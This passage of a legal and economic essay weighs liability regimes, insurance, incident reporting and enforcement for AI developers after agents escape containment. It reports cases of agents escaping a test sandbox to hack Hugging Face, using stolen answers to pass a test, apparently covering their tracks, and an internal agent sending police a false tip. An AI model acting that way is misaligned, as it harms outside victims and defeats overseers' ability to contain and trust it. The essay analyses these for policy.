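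| Slabe's offence | An AI system causes harm above a threshold | None for the prosecution to prove | Reasonable precautions and due diligence | The company | Not set |
| Florida proposal | An AI system takes part in a crime | Not specified | Not specified | Companies that own, control or distribute the system | Fines, payments to victims, monitoring, suspension in Florida |
| UK superintelligence bill, main offence | Working towards superintelligence | Intention or reckless disregard | For individuals, the three-part defence | Companies and the individuals responsible | Life; for companies, the greater of £18 million and 10% of turnover |
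| The severe rule | Loss of control | None | None | The company and its leaders | Prison |

Only the severe rule is strict in the full sense, with no mental state and no defence based on care. The responsible officer doctrine comes next, because powerlessness is a narrow defence. Slabe's offence is strict in form, since the prosecution doesn't have to prove a guilty mind, but Slabe calls it in substance a negligence offence with the burden of proof reversed. (Canadian lawyers would call it strict liability and keep the term absolute liability for offences with no such defence, so the same bill could be described differently in Toronto and New York.)

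Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, goes further than Slabe and recommends strict liability offences for developers in cases of public harm and systemic risk. Krook imagines an agent that commits a crime by hiring people online, each of whom does a small job without knowing its purpose. The workers are innocent, the user asked for something legal, and the developer didn't foresee the plan, so no one could be convicted of a crime that requires a guilty human.

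### One approval, several outcomes

Suppose the chief executive in the hospital case personally approved the test. The safety team had written in a memo that the test environment was sealed and an escape was very unlikely. The chief executive asked whether outside experts had checked it, learned that they had, and signed. The model then escaped through a flaw nobody knew about, and two patients died.

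Under the severe rule, the chief executive is guilty. Under an AI version of the responsible officer doctrine, the result depends on what "powerless" means. The chief executive could not have fixed an unknown flaw, but could have cancelled the test. If a court decides that the power to cancel is enough to defeat the defence, the defence will protect almost no one senior, because a chief executive can nearly always cancel something. *Park* doesn't settle this, since Acme could have got rid of the rats without closing its warehouses.

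The AI Agent Accountability Act would probably not lead to a conviction, because the company had followed every safety practice then common in the industry. Only the company could be tried for Slabe's offence, and its best evidence would be the memo and the outside review. The chief executive knew there was a small risk, but signing after an independent check does not fall far below the standard expected under an AI version of section 36.

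Florida's proposal might not cover the hospital attack. It applies when an AI system takes part in a crime, and hacking is a crime only if someone intends it. Ikner's alleged crime had a human suspect, but no human meant to attack the hospital. There might therefore be no crime for the model to take part in, unless the statute treated the model's own behaviour as criminal.

Under the UK bill, the court would ask whether the company had set out to improve the model's hacking skill or had recklessly risked creating superintelligence. If it had, the chief executive could be guilty before the test began, whether or not the model later escaped. If the company had only measured a skill the model already had, there might be no offence, even though two people died.

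If the memo also mentioned that agents in an earlier test had reached the internet for an hour and that the team never found out how, approving the new test without an answer would look reckless. The section 36 model could then produce a conviction, and the company's defence under Slabe's offence would be much weaker. The severe rule would give the same result for both chief executives, except perhaps at sentencing.

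### The arguments about strict personal liability

Fines may have little effect on the people who make the decisions. When PG&E was fined for 84 deaths, for example, the company paid. Baker, writing for Resilience, gives examples of accidents for which AI executives should fear prison, such as an AI system that hacks a city's traffic controls and causes crashes, or one that falsifies a drug trial so that regulators approve a useless medicine. But Baker has in mind companies that omit necessary safeguards, and a negligence offence would already cover them. Strict liability is needed only to punish executives who included those safeguards, or whose carelessness prosecutors can't prove.

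Foresight is difficult to prove in AI cases. Giannini and Kwik (2023), in *Negligence Failures and Negligence Fixes*, discuss whether a defendant must have foreseen the specific harm or only a general risk of harm. Almost every developer of a system that learns foresees that something might go wrong, but almost none foresees exactly what. Courts would therefore convict hardly anyone if they required specific foresight, and would come close to imposing strict liability if they accepted general foresight. A legislature could avoid both results by listing concrete duties, such as monitoring agents' internet connections during a test, and punishing executives who neglect them.

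The best argument for strict liability is that it gives executives a strong reason to ask their staff about dangers. If the law punishes only executives who knew of a danger, they are safer when their staff tell them less. At OpenAI, different teams saw different warning signs, so the company's leaders could plausibly say that nobody told them what the signs meant together. Krook calls this the problem of "many hands". But failing to ask is a kind of fault, and the law can punish it directly. British banking regulators, for instance, require every senior manager to have a written statement of what they are responsible for, which makes it harder to blame someone else later.

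The objection to this, from Morissette, is that it's wrong to punish people who have done nothing blameworthy. Frankfurter's answer was that executives choose their position and can investigate, while the public can do neither. That is persuasive for AI executives, who are well paid and have publicly warned about the dangers of their own products. But it is much more persuasive for a $250 fine than for ten years in prison, and the courts that accepted it were dealing with light sentences.

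Slabe adds that the law usually keeps strict liability for activities with narrow benefits, such as transporting nuclear waste, whereas AI has many uses that a harsh rule might discourage. This is unconvincing as a description of criminal law, because the responsible officer doctrine developed around food and medicine, which everyone needs. Slabe argues more convincingly that convicting a company that could prove it had done everything right would make a conviction mean less.

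Critics also worry about scapegoats. Giannini and Kwik warn that merely requiring constant human oversight of an AI system can lead to unfair blame, because the overseer may have no real control over it. After Deepwater Horizon, prosecutors charged the supervisors on the rig and nobody in the onshore chain of command for the well. Strict liability for chief executives should reduce this risk, since it falls on the person with authority rather than the person nearest the accident. But if companies can choose who is responsible, a developer could appoint a "head of containment" with a small budget and no power to stop a test. A statute should therefore name the chief executive, or whoever can actually cancel the test.

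Reversing the burden of proof avoids full strict liability but can be unfair to individual executives. It is reasonable for a company, which has the logs and knows what precautions it took. An executive who has since left may have no access to the logs, and could go to prison because of a doubt that would normally lead to an acquittal. In 2002 the English Court of Appeal allowed a reversed burden in a workplace safety case, partly because the defendant faced a fine, not prison. The UK superintelligence bill combines a reversed burden with a possible life sentence, so a court might well interpret its defence more generously than the wording suggests. American legislatures have more freedom to make defendants prove a defence, as long as the prosecution still proves every element of the crime.

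The cases therefore give some support to a minor offence, with a maximum sentence of perhaps a year, for executives who could have prevented a clearly defined violation and did not. Longer sentences need proof of fault, and section 36 is a better starting point for them than the responsible officer doctrine.

### Past accidents

None of these new offences could apply to the intrusions of summer 2026. The American constitution forbids Congress and the states from punishing conduct that was not a crime when it happened, and the European Convention on Human Rights binds the United Kingdom to a similar rule. Prosecutors who want to charge someone over the Hugging Face attack must use the laws that existed in July.

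Legislatures have more freedom to impose civil liability for past conduct than criminal liability. In 1980, Congress passed a law that made companies pay to clean up toxic waste they had already dumped, and courts upheld it. A new criminal law can still cover conduct that continues after it takes effect. Under ControlAI's draft, which would come into force three months after royal assent, each further day of prohibited work would count as a new offence. A developer could not be prosecuted for building a banned system before that date, but its executives could be prosecuted if they kept it running.

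## Would the threat make developers more careful?

A new offence can't apply to the intrusions of summer 2026, so the main reason to adopt the severe rule would be to prevent future accidents. Several senators argue that civil and criminal liability would give AI companies more incentive to stop attacks by rogue agents, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. But a bigger penalty doesn't always make a company more careful, partly because the company can't lose more than it owns.

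### Limited assets

In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), the economist Steven Shavell analyzed liability for harm that a company cannot fully pay for. Suppose a company has assets W and its activity has a probability p of causing harm H. The public's expected loss is p × H. The company's expected loss is the same if it could pay in full, but only p × W if it could not.

Suppose a developer has $100 billion in assets and a model with a 1% chance of doing $1,000 billion of harm. The public's expected loss is $10 billion, but the developer's is only $1 billion because it can't lose more than its assets. A $3 billion precaution that halves the risk is worth buying because it would save the public $5 billion. But it would save the developer only $0.5 billion, so a developer that cares only about money would skip it.

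Negligence law gives the developer a slightly stronger incentive. If a court would consider the developer careful with the precaution and careless without it, buying the precaution removes all $1 billion of expected liability instead of half, but that saving is still less than $3 billion.

The law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), prefers negligence to strict liability partly for this reason. In one example, a developer with $5 billion in assets might cause $200 billion of harm and can choose between three safety programmes. Spending $10 million cuts the risk from 2% to 1%, $50 million cuts it to 0.5%, and $200 million cuts it to 0.1%. Ramakrishnan thinks negligence gives the developer a significant incentive to adopt both of the better programmes.

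A negligence rule would make the developer more careful only if it required the $50 million programme. The cheapest programme costs $10 million and leaves a 1% chance of losing $5 billion, for an expected cost of $60 million. The developer would therefore save money by buying the $50 million programme if that freed it from liability. Under strict liability, it would still owe damages after an accident, so it would stay with the cheapest programme. If the law required the $200 million programme, which is best for the public, the developer would rather be negligent because complying would cost more than the $60 million it expects to lose otherwise.

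Ramakrishnan also disputes Gabriel Weil's claim that negligence law can't cover the decision whether to build or release a dangerous model. In *Bolton v Stone* (1951), a case about a woman hit by a cricket ball, a British judge said that nobody should play cricket on a ground where it creates a substantial risk. A court could likewise decide that releasing a model was careless because too much risk remained. If that is right, the families in the hospital case have a better negligence claim than the developer's compliance with industry practice suggests. Ryan Calo, who doubts that judges will impose strict liability, told Axios that negligence law can still push developers to test better, as it has in computer security.

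### What automatic insolvency adds

Now suppose that the law makes the developer insolvent whenever its model escapes, even if the escape is harmless. The chance of an escape is 10%, which includes the 1% chance of catastrophe, and the $3 billion precaution halves both. The precaution reduces the owners' expected loss from $10 billion to $5 billion, which is a bigger saving than its cost, so they buy it.

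The rule works in this case because harmless escapes are common enough to make up for the damages that nobody could collect after a catastrophe. If q is the probability of any escape, p the probability of a catastrophe, W the developer's assets and H the harm from a catastrophe, then the owners' expected loss is q × W and the public's is p × H. These are equal when q/p = H/W. In the example, both ratios are ten.

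A legislature would know neither ratio. If the chance of a mostly harmless escape were 40%, the developer would pay up to $20 billion for a precaution worth only $5 billion to the public. It might also abandon useful research. By contrast, a start-up with $1 billion in assets would still skip the precaution if the chance of escape were 10%, because the precaution would save its owners only $50 million.

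Optimism also weakens the threat. If the managers of the $100 billion developer believe that the chance of an escape is 1% rather than 10%, they expect the precaution to save the owners $0.5 billion, the same amount they expected before the rule existed.

### A penalty that can't get worse

Automatic insolvency costs the owners as much after a harmless escape as after a catastrophe, so it gives them no reason to limit the damage once they have lost control. Suppose an escaped model has done $1 billion of harm and will do another $20 billion unless the developer spends $2 billion on finding and deleting its copies. Under ordinary strict liability, a developer with $100 billion would save $18 billion by acting, but under automatic insolvency its owners would save nothing because they have already lost everything.

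The rule can also direct safety spending to the wrong place. For example, suppose two precautions each cost $3 billion. The first cuts the chance of a harmless escape from 9% to 4% but leaves the 1% chance of catastrophe unchanged. The second only halves the chance of catastrophe. The first reduces the owners' expected losses by $5 billion and the second by $0.5 billion, so only the first is worth its price to them, although the public needs the second far more.

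Hiding an escape could save the owners up to W, the company's entire value. Even with a 90% chance of discovery, the owners of the $100 billion developer would gain $10 billion on average by keeping quiet. A fine for hiding the escape would not deter them, because the company would have no money left to pay it. Prison could still deter executives, but only if the sentence for concealment is much longer than the sentence for the escape. If losing control already carries the maximum sentence, lying about it would add little to an executive's punishment. The severe rule would therefore depend heavily on reporting duties and on people outside the company who could check its logs.

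Automatic insolvency might handle one problem better than ordinary damages. Ramakrishnan points out that a developer that expects to lose a ruinous lawsuit may "gamble for resurrection" by taking bigger risks, since only a huge success can save it. In AI, this could mean racing to build a more powerful model before the court reaches judgment. If a receiver took over on the day of the finding, the owners would have no time to gamble, unless they had hidden the escape and so delayed the finding.

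### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil would also use smaller accidents to make developers pay for catastrophes that might have happened, and the payment would depend on the size of the risk. On AXRP, Weil gives the example of a system that does limited harm but could have done far worse. The chance that it would kill a million people was 0.01%, and the chance that it would wipe out humanity was 0.0001%. That is about 8,100 expected deaths, counting only people alive today. At $10 million per death, roughly the figure that American regulators use, the risk alone comes to about $81 billion.

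The formula appears in Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*:

S = N × (CP/CT) × (EP/EA)

- S is the punitive damages that one claimant receives.
- N is the expected harm from disasters too large for anyone to collect damages, judged by what the developer knew or should have known when it trained or released the model.
- CP is the claimant's ordinary compensation, and CT is the total compensable harm.
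- EP measures how far precautions against this claimant's injury would also reduce the risk of disaster, and EA is the average for all the injuries.

An injury has an EP of 1 if precautions that halve it also halve the risk of disaster, and an EP of 0.2 if they reduce that risk by only 10%.

For example, suppose a model has a 1% chance of doing $1,000 billion of harm, so N is $10 billion. It actually does $1 billion of harm, half to hospitals it hacks and half to companies that follow its mistaken tax advice. Containment would prevent both the hacking and the disaster, so EP is 1 for the hospitals. Better tax advice would do much less to prevent a disaster, so EP is 0.2 for the companies, and the average EP is 0.6. The hospitals receive $10 billion × 0.5 × 1/0.6, or about $8.3 billion, and the companies receive about $1.7 billion.

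Unlike automatic insolvency, this rewards a developer for making the worst outcome less likely. If the developer halves the chance of disaster, N falls to $5 billion and so do the punitive damages, even if the model still hacks the hospitals.

Weil defines CT in the formula as the expected compensable harm, but also suggests measuring it by the harm that the system has actually done. The size of the award depends on which is used. Suppose only one in ten models this risky causes any injury that leads to a lawsuit. If CT is the actual harm, a developer that pays $10 billion after such an injury pays $1 billion on average for $10 billion of risk. If CT is the expected harm, the award is ten times larger, or $100 billion. That is everything the developer owns, so the formula would have much the same effect as automatic insolvency.

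Courts would struggle to estimate N. Weil suggests that experts test whether a model could cause each kind of disaster and how likely it would be to do so, then add up the expected harm. The total would be a minimum, because the tests can't cover every possibility. Weil accepts errors as long as juries don't consistently award too much or too little. But a developer can't pay more than it owns, so awards that are far too high don't make up for awards that are far too low.

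American law is a further obstacle. Courts currently award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness. A statute could remove that requirement, but it couldn't change the constitutional limit on the size of awards. The hospitals' award would be about 17 times their compensation, well above the ratio the Supreme Court normally allows.

Weil admits in *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk* that developers might prevent the small accidents that would serve as warnings without doing much to prevent catastrophes. The paper proposes giving heavy weight to EP, so that an injury closely linked to disaster costs the developer more. This requires knowing which small failures are related to the large ones, which researchers don't yet know.

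### Insurance as regulation

If the law required insurance for the full $1,000 billion, the developer would pay for the $3 billion precaution, because halving the risk could cut its premium from about $10 billion to $5 billion.

The developer would need about $500 billion of cover before the precaution paid for itself, and that much isn't available. Weil told AXRP that policies tend to cover at most about $10 billion. With a policy of that size, the developer and its insurer could pay at most $110 billion after a catastrophe, so the precaution would save them $0.55 billion instead of $0.5 billion.

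Insurance can also make a company more careless, because someone else will pay for its accidents. Economists call this moral hazard. Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that insurers reduce harm only when there is something for them to correct, such as limited assets, overconfident managers or competition that discourages safety research. They must also be able to counter moral hazard, for example by inspecting the policyholder, adjusting premiums to its behaviour or refusing to cover it. Whether this succeeds depends on the kinds of risk, policyholder and insurer involved, and on how much insurers compete.

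Trout expects insurance to work best for rare, severe accidents that hurt people who aren't the company's customers. A hospital that never used a careless company's products can't put pressure on it by ceasing to buy them, as a customer could. One of Trout's examples closely resembles the hospital case: a model copies itself to outside servers during testing and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone stops it.

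For frontier AI, Trout recommends a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, which is an insurer that its policyholders own. It would cover the few leading developers for catastrophic risks only. This avoids a common problem in competitive markets, where insurers sometimes underprice risk to win customers. Trout would also bar developers from simply insuring themselves through a subsidiary. Trout doesn't expect such an insurer to appear unless the law requires developers to be covered. (Trout works for an AI insurance business, but it did not fund the research.)

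One objection is that AI disasters may be too closely linked for any insurer to spread the risk. In *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, Logue (2026) argues that whether strict liability is suitable depends on the kind of risk that remains, who can reduce it and who can insure it. Strict liability is unsuitable for financial advice from AI, because a market crash hits everyone at once. A flaw shared by thousands of copies of one model might also cause many losses at once.

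In a talk advertised by Harvard College (2026), Weil combined several of these ideas into a framework of strict liability, punitive damages for uninsurable risks, and insurance requirements that increase with a model's dangerous capabilities. Tying the requirements to capabilities would help with small developers, because a start-up with a very dangerous model would need as much insurance as a large company with an equally dangerous one.

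### Making rivals pay

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that when a developer can't pay the full cost of a catastrophe, its rivals should pay the rest, with riskier developers paying more. American states already run funds through which surviving insurers cover the claims of a failed one, and nuclear reactor owners share costs in a similar way.

Suppose the $100 billion developer has six rivals of the same size. After the $1,000 billion catastrophe, the rivals owe the remaining $900 billion but can pay only $600 billion, so the whole industry goes bankrupt. The $3 billion precaution still saves the original developer only $0.5 billion, but it now saves each rival $0.5 billion too. Together the seven companies save $3.5 billion, which is more than the precaution costs, so it would make sense for them to share the cost.

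Developers would have to agree on who pays, and each would prefer that the others did. Friedman hopes that rivals would monitor each other, share safety tools and agree on common standards, and suggests an exemption from competition law so that they can. Such cooperation is plausible in an industry with so few companies, but it could also give the leading developers an excuse to exclude new ones.

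Friedman suggests estimating a developer's riskiness from the computing power it uses, the size of its models and its AI revenue. These mostly measure a company's size. A large developer that doubled its spending on safety would owe the same share as before, so the formula should also include something like the results of independent safety tests.

Developers might be less careful about their own accidents if rivals shared the bill. Friedman's simplest remedy is for rivals to pay nothing until the responsible developer has run out of money. But Friedman doubts that bankrupting that developer is always wise, because it may be the company best able to prevent further harm, and a less careful rival or a foreign competitor might acquire its staff and technology. Friedman's alternatives include having rivals contribute only above a fixed sum, perhaps as a loan that the responsible company must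 repay. The severe rule would not allow this kind of rescue.

### Would developers stop looking for problems?

Companies that test a dangerous product create evidence that lawyers can use against them. Ramakrishnan thinks this matters more for AI than for most products, because society relies heavily on developers to discover what their models can do. A test that reveals a risk may help a developer show that it was careful, but it can also help victims prove that the model caused their injuries and that the developer knew about the danger.

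In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that an internal agent had tried to fill in visa applications and had sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder (Kahn 2026, *Strict liability is gaining traction*). The applications were never complete enough to process, and the police system flagged the tip as spam. Anthropic apparently found out months later by searching its agents' logs. If finding an unauthorised action made the company insolvent, its shareholders would not want it to search.

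One reply is that strict liability reduces this problem, because liability no longer depends on what the company knew. Ramakrishnan only partly agrees, because proof that executives knew about a danger would still lead to larger awards, and strict liability makes evidence that the model caused the harm even more costly for the company.

Ramakrishnan proposes making negligence easier to prove. If a model does something that would be a serious crime if a human did it, a jury could find the developer careless without further evidence, and the developer could defend itself by showing what precautions it took. Safety tests would then help the developer as well as the victims, though the developer would still have some reason to avoid tests that might go badly.

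Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures also consider extra damages for developers that cause harm and fail to look for it, report it or hire independent investigators. If a developer was legally at fault for a catastrophe and had never hired such investigators, its officers and directors could be personally liable. This resembles the severe rule, but executives could protect themselves by hiring the investigators.

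Ramakrishnan doubts that even these changes would be enough, and wants regulators or independent experts to check developers' work before anyone is hurt. In 2024 Ramakrishnan wrote in the Wall Street Journal that detailed regulation might be premature and that tort law was the better approach, but now says that highly dangerous capabilities are emerging. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil 2024) gives liability a much larger role. Weil's strongest argument is that nobody, including the government, knows exactly how to make a powerful model safe. Liability leaves that question to the developers, who have most of the expertise. But they will find the answer only if they investigate their own failures, so Weil's approach needs some protection for companies that do.

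### Open models and competition with customers

Kahn warns that strict liability could curtail open-source AI. A developer that publishes a model's weights can't monitor how people use downloaded copies, and can't withdraw or fix them. If the developer is liable for whatever those copies do, the safest choice is not to publish. Independent researchers, who need the weights to study how a model works internally, would then have fewer models to study, and customers would have fewer alternatives to a few large companies.

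Ramakrishnan describes how the threat of liability could instead make developers less careful. When customers use a model through the developer's own servers, the logs may be evidence that it carried out a particular cyberattack. When attackers run a downloaded copy, victims may never be able to prove which model they used. A developer that cares only about avoiding lawsuits might therefore publish its most dangerous model. A careless decision to publish could itself count against the developer under negligence law, but it makes no difference under strict liability. Whether the threat makes developers more or less careful overall probably depends on how easily investigators can identify the model behind an attack.

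Some scholars oppose special treatment for open models. Choi, in *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI*, compares such treatment to the discredited rule that charities didn't have to pay for the harm they caused. Atkinson (2025), in *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt*, would protect only genuine non-commercial research that meets strict conditions. This exception is sensible for a small university model, but a dangerous model is no safer when its developer has academic motives.

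Kahn also warns that strict liability might push AI developers to compete with their own customers. Suppose a developer sells access to its model to a company that makes software for hospitals. If the developer must pay for any harm, it may want to control how hospitals use the model, and the easiest way to do that is to sell its own hospital software. It would also keep the profit it needs to cover the risk. Customers already worry that developers will compete with them, although Semafor notes that the AI companies say they won't.

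A developer could charge riskier customers more or require them to follow safety rules instead of competing with them. Developers are most likely to compete with customers under a law like the ARCH Act, which makes developers strictly liable, exempts the companies that deploy their models and voids contracts that pass the liability on.

### Evidence from other industries

The best evidence on limited assets comes from research on environmental damage. Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins (1990) compared American industries that exposed workers to long-term hazards, such as carcinogens, with less dangerous ones. They estimated that attempts to avoid liability increased the number of small corporations in the economy by about 20% between 1967 and 1980. Greater liability can therefore move dangerous work to companies that can't pay for the harm.

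Judson Boomhower (2019) studied what happened when Texas required oil and gas producers to provide a financial guarantee that the state could use if they went bankrupt. About 6% of producers left the market immediately, and these were mostly small companies with worse environmental records. The smallest 80% of those that stayed cut oil production by about 5% on average, while large producers changed little. Pollution also fell. This is good evidence that companies are more careful when they are required to be able to pay for damage. But the guarantees were usually no more than $250,000, so the study can't show whether insurance would work for a catastrophe costing hundreds of billions.

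Workers' compensation allows a direct comparison of negligence and strict liability. In the early twentieth century, American states began, at different times, to make employers pay for workplace injuries without proof of fault. James Chelius (1976) found that deaths from machinery fell after the change. Price Fishback (1987) found that deaths in coal mines rose, probably because miners worked with little supervision and took more risks once they could count on compensation. The machinery result is more relevant to an escaped AI model, because the model's victims can do little to prevent the accident, although some, such as hospitals, control their own computer security.

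No known study isolates the effect of prosecuting managers after industrial accidents. The closest evidence concerns bankers in New England between 1867 and 1880, who could owe money personally if their banks failed. New laws protected married women's property from their husbands' creditors, so bankers who married after the change had less to lose. Peter Koudijs, Laura Salisbury and Gurpal Sran (2021) found that banks run by these men borrowed more and lost more in the depression of the 1870s. Personal liability seems to make managers more cautious, at least when it threatens their money. The effect of prison is less certain, and research on ordinary crime generally finds that the chance of being caught deters people more than the length of the sentence.

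The evidence for frequent checks by outsiders is stronger. California's workplace safety agency inspected some businesses at random, which let David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson (2012) compare them with similar businesses that it hadn't inspected. The inspected businesses had 9.4% fewer injuries and 26% lower injury costs. In a study of federal safety rules, Johnson (2020) estimated that one press release about a serious violator improved compliance at other workplaces as much as 210 inspections would. These penalties were tiny compared with insolvency, but the companies had good reason to expect them.

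## How would the rule be enforced?

Even small penalties can work when companies expect someone to check. Under the severe rule, authorities would have to find out about an escape, secure the evidence and prove whose model was responsible. In the hospital case, any of these steps could fail.

### Who would notice?

The hospital's staff would see corrupted records and a failed scheduling system within hours. Nothing on their screens would show that an AI model was responsible, so they would probably blame a criminal gang and wait for a ransom demand.

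Hugging Face handled the attack better than most hospitals would. The agents carried out more than 17,000 actions within hours. According to the law firm Thompson Coburn (2026), the company reconstructed their path using its security records and AI-assisted analysis. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that Hugging Face shut down the intrusion on its own, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its testing. Hugging Face has since improved its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

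Other victims may notice nothing, like the two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact. If the developer isn't looking for incidents either, no case starts. KQED warned in July that silence from Meta, Google DeepMind and other developers didn't mean they had no incidents to disclose. The news about Meta's model came out about two weeks later.

### What the developer must report

The developer must report the attack on the hospital because two people died. Once it discovers that its model was responsible, California's SB 53 gives it 15 days to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert an authority if people are still in imminent danger. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, allows 72 hours. California's maximum penalty for not reporting is $1 million per violation, which is tiny compared with losing a $40 billion company.

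The developer might have had nothing to report if nobody had been hurt. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains that California, New York and Illinois share a definition of a critical safety incident, and that three of its four categories require actual harm. Without such harm, only the fourth category, which covers models that deceive their developers, could apply. The paper tests the Hugging Face intrusion against each of that category's conditions.

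The rule would apply only if the agents used deceptive techniques against OpenAI to get around its controls or monitoring. They bypassed its restrictions and tried to pass the test with stolen answers, but they may have been using every means available rather than trying to deceive OpenAI. In July nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had hidden what they were doing. 葉, reporting on a Senate hearing in September, describes them as trying to cover their tracks. That makes deception easier to prove, provided they were hiding from OpenAI and not only from Hugging Face.

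The deception must also have happened outside a test designed to provoke it. KQED reads this as excluding the kind of test OpenAI was running, while Arnold and Llerena read it as not excluding that test. Arnold and Llerena's reading fits the wording better, because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking skill in a closed environment, not to provoke an attack on a real company.

Finally, the incident must show a materially greater risk of catastrophe. This is the hardest condition to meet, because nobody was injured and the financial harm was limited. Arnold and Llerena conclude that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report. They also object that a company often can't tell whether an incident reveals a greater risk until somebody investigates it. Even a mandatory report has to include little more than the date and a short summary.

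The European Union's AI Act has a similar weakness. Its definition of a serious incident includes deaths, so it could cover the hospital attack. But LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* finds that only one category, serious harm to property or the environment, might plausibly fit the Hugging Face intrusion.

### Logs, weights and test records

Investigators would want the logs of what the model did, its weights, and the records of the test, including the instructions given and any safeguards that staff had switched off. The developer holds nearly all of this. The hospital's records show what an intruder did on its network but not who sent it.

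The weights matter because developers keep training their models, and the version that attacked the hospital may be gone within weeks. With the original weights, investigators could repeat the test to see how often the model breaks out. They would need to run it many times because a model can behave differently each time.

Strict liability makes some of this evidence unnecessary. Arnold and Llerena list questions that outsiders could not answer in July, such as how hard the test environment was to escape, whether the instructions had encouraged cheating, and whether OpenAI had seen similar incidents before. The answers would be central to a negligence case. Under the severe rule, they would matter mainly for sentencing and for preventing the next accident. Prosecutors would still have to prove what limits the developer had set and when it could have stopped the model.

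An American company can't withhold its records by claiming that they incriminate it, because the constitutional privilege against self-incrimination protects only human beings. Its chief executive can still use the privilege to refuse to testify. Trade secrets are a poor reason on their own to withhold logs, because a court can order outsiders to keep them confidential.

Reading the logs may be harder than getting them. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing company Apollo Research, warned the Senate hearing that within 12 months models might develop a language that humans can't understand, according to 葉. He asked Congress to require readable records of models' reasoning. LaCasse's *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* reports that Hobbhahn also wants independent researchers to have the same access as employees while a model is in development. Those researchers could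 later testify about whether the logs were complete.

The government needs its own experts too. In July, a White House official said the federal team that tests frontier models could "certainly benefit" from more resources but that hiring was difficult (Whitford, 2026, *Hugging Face hack shows need for strong US AI testing body*).

### Which model did it, and for whom?

Hugging Face went to the police without knowing whose agents had attacked it, and OpenAI later identified whose they were. In the hospital case, investigators could compare the times, network addresses and stolen passwords in the hospital's records with those in the developer's. Without the developer's records, they might trace the attack only as far as a rented server.

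If investigators identify the model and customers were already using it, the attack might have come from the developer's own test, a customer's agent that exceeded its instructions, or a criminal who ordered it. Investigators could usually tell which from the instructions in the logs. An order to attack the hospital would suggest that the user was responsible, whereas a request to tidy up a spreadsheet would suggest loss of control. If a deployer had given the agent the hospital's passwords and turned off its monitoring, a court might divide the blame.

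Even under strict liability, the hospital in a civil case has to show that the defendant's model more likely than not caused the harm, whereas a criminal jury must be sure of it beyond reasonable doubt. If there was a 20% chance that a thief was running a stolen copy, the developer could owe the full $500 million while a jury acquitted its chief executive. A law on automatic insolvency would have to specify which standard applied, and the criminal standard is more appropriate for a penalty that closes a company.

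Private lawsuits could also help enforce the rule. At the Senate hearing, the law professor Paul Ohm suggested letting consumers sue developers and deployers under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act when an AI agent commits a cyberattack, according to LaCasse. Ohm would make the companies strictly liable if the attack caused death or serious injury. Victims' families could then sue even if prosecutors decided not to act.

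### Three bills in Congress

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), Ted Lieu's bill in the US House of Representatives, is aimed at models that are still running. If the Department of Homeland Security ordered a company to restrict or shut down a model, the company would have to preserve the model's weights and telemetry (the automatic record of what the system did). The company would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, but the order would stay in force, and the request would fail if the department didn't answer within five days. The company could also challenge the order in a federal appeals court.

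The duty to preserve evidence starts only with the order. Since a company would have 15 days to report an incident, its logs could disappear before the department knew that there was anything to save. The duty should start when the company discovers the incident.

A bigger problem is that the bill excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing" and covers only systems that a company offers to others. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the July breach began inside a test and involved an unreleased model. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, so a lawyer could argue that the exclusion doesn't apply to agents on the open internet. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", and the research model had no customers. The hospital attack would probably fall outside the bill for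 the same reasons.

The penalties are also modest for a company with $40 billion in assets, like the developer in the hospital case. Even at the maximum of $20 million a day for defying a shutdown order, the penalties would take almost five and a half years to reach that amount. The maximum for other violations would be $2 million a day.

The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would have done more in July. A developer would have to report a loss of control even if it harmed nobody, although the bill doesn't define "loss of control". The report would be due within 72 hours of the developer having good reason to believe an incident had occurred. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on LessWrong, notes that an earlier draft allowed 15 days. If people were in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer would have to tell the police within 24 hours. Large developers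 would also have to send the Commerce Department summaries, normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally.

An outside auditor would check each year whether a large developer had followed its own published safety rules. The largest developers would also need a licensed verifier, with access to unredacted records, to assess whether those rules were good enough. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the commerce secretary, who could suspend the model, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Wilfully violating a suspension order would be a crime. This system is closer to bank regulation than to anything in current AI law. The auditors' reports could also become important evidence after an accident.

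As introduced, the bill would also stop states from imposing new reporting duties. Trahan has since outlined a version that would keep stricter state laws. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that in August another member of Congress, Suhas Subramanyam, asked for language on containing models and for a committee vote in September. No such vote is known to have taken place, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the bill as pending in committee.

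The Stop Rogue AI Act would help potential victims protect their networks. It would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) write standards for finding every agent on a network, verifying who built and operates it, and cutting off its access, according to the Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026). NIST would have a year to write the standards, which would also cover tamper-proof logs. They would be voluntary for most organisations, as Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* reports, though the bill would push federal contractors to meet them. An escaped agent has no reason to identify itself, so a hospital, for example, would have to lock out every agent without valid credentials, and even that wouldn't stop an agent that had stolen a nurse's password.

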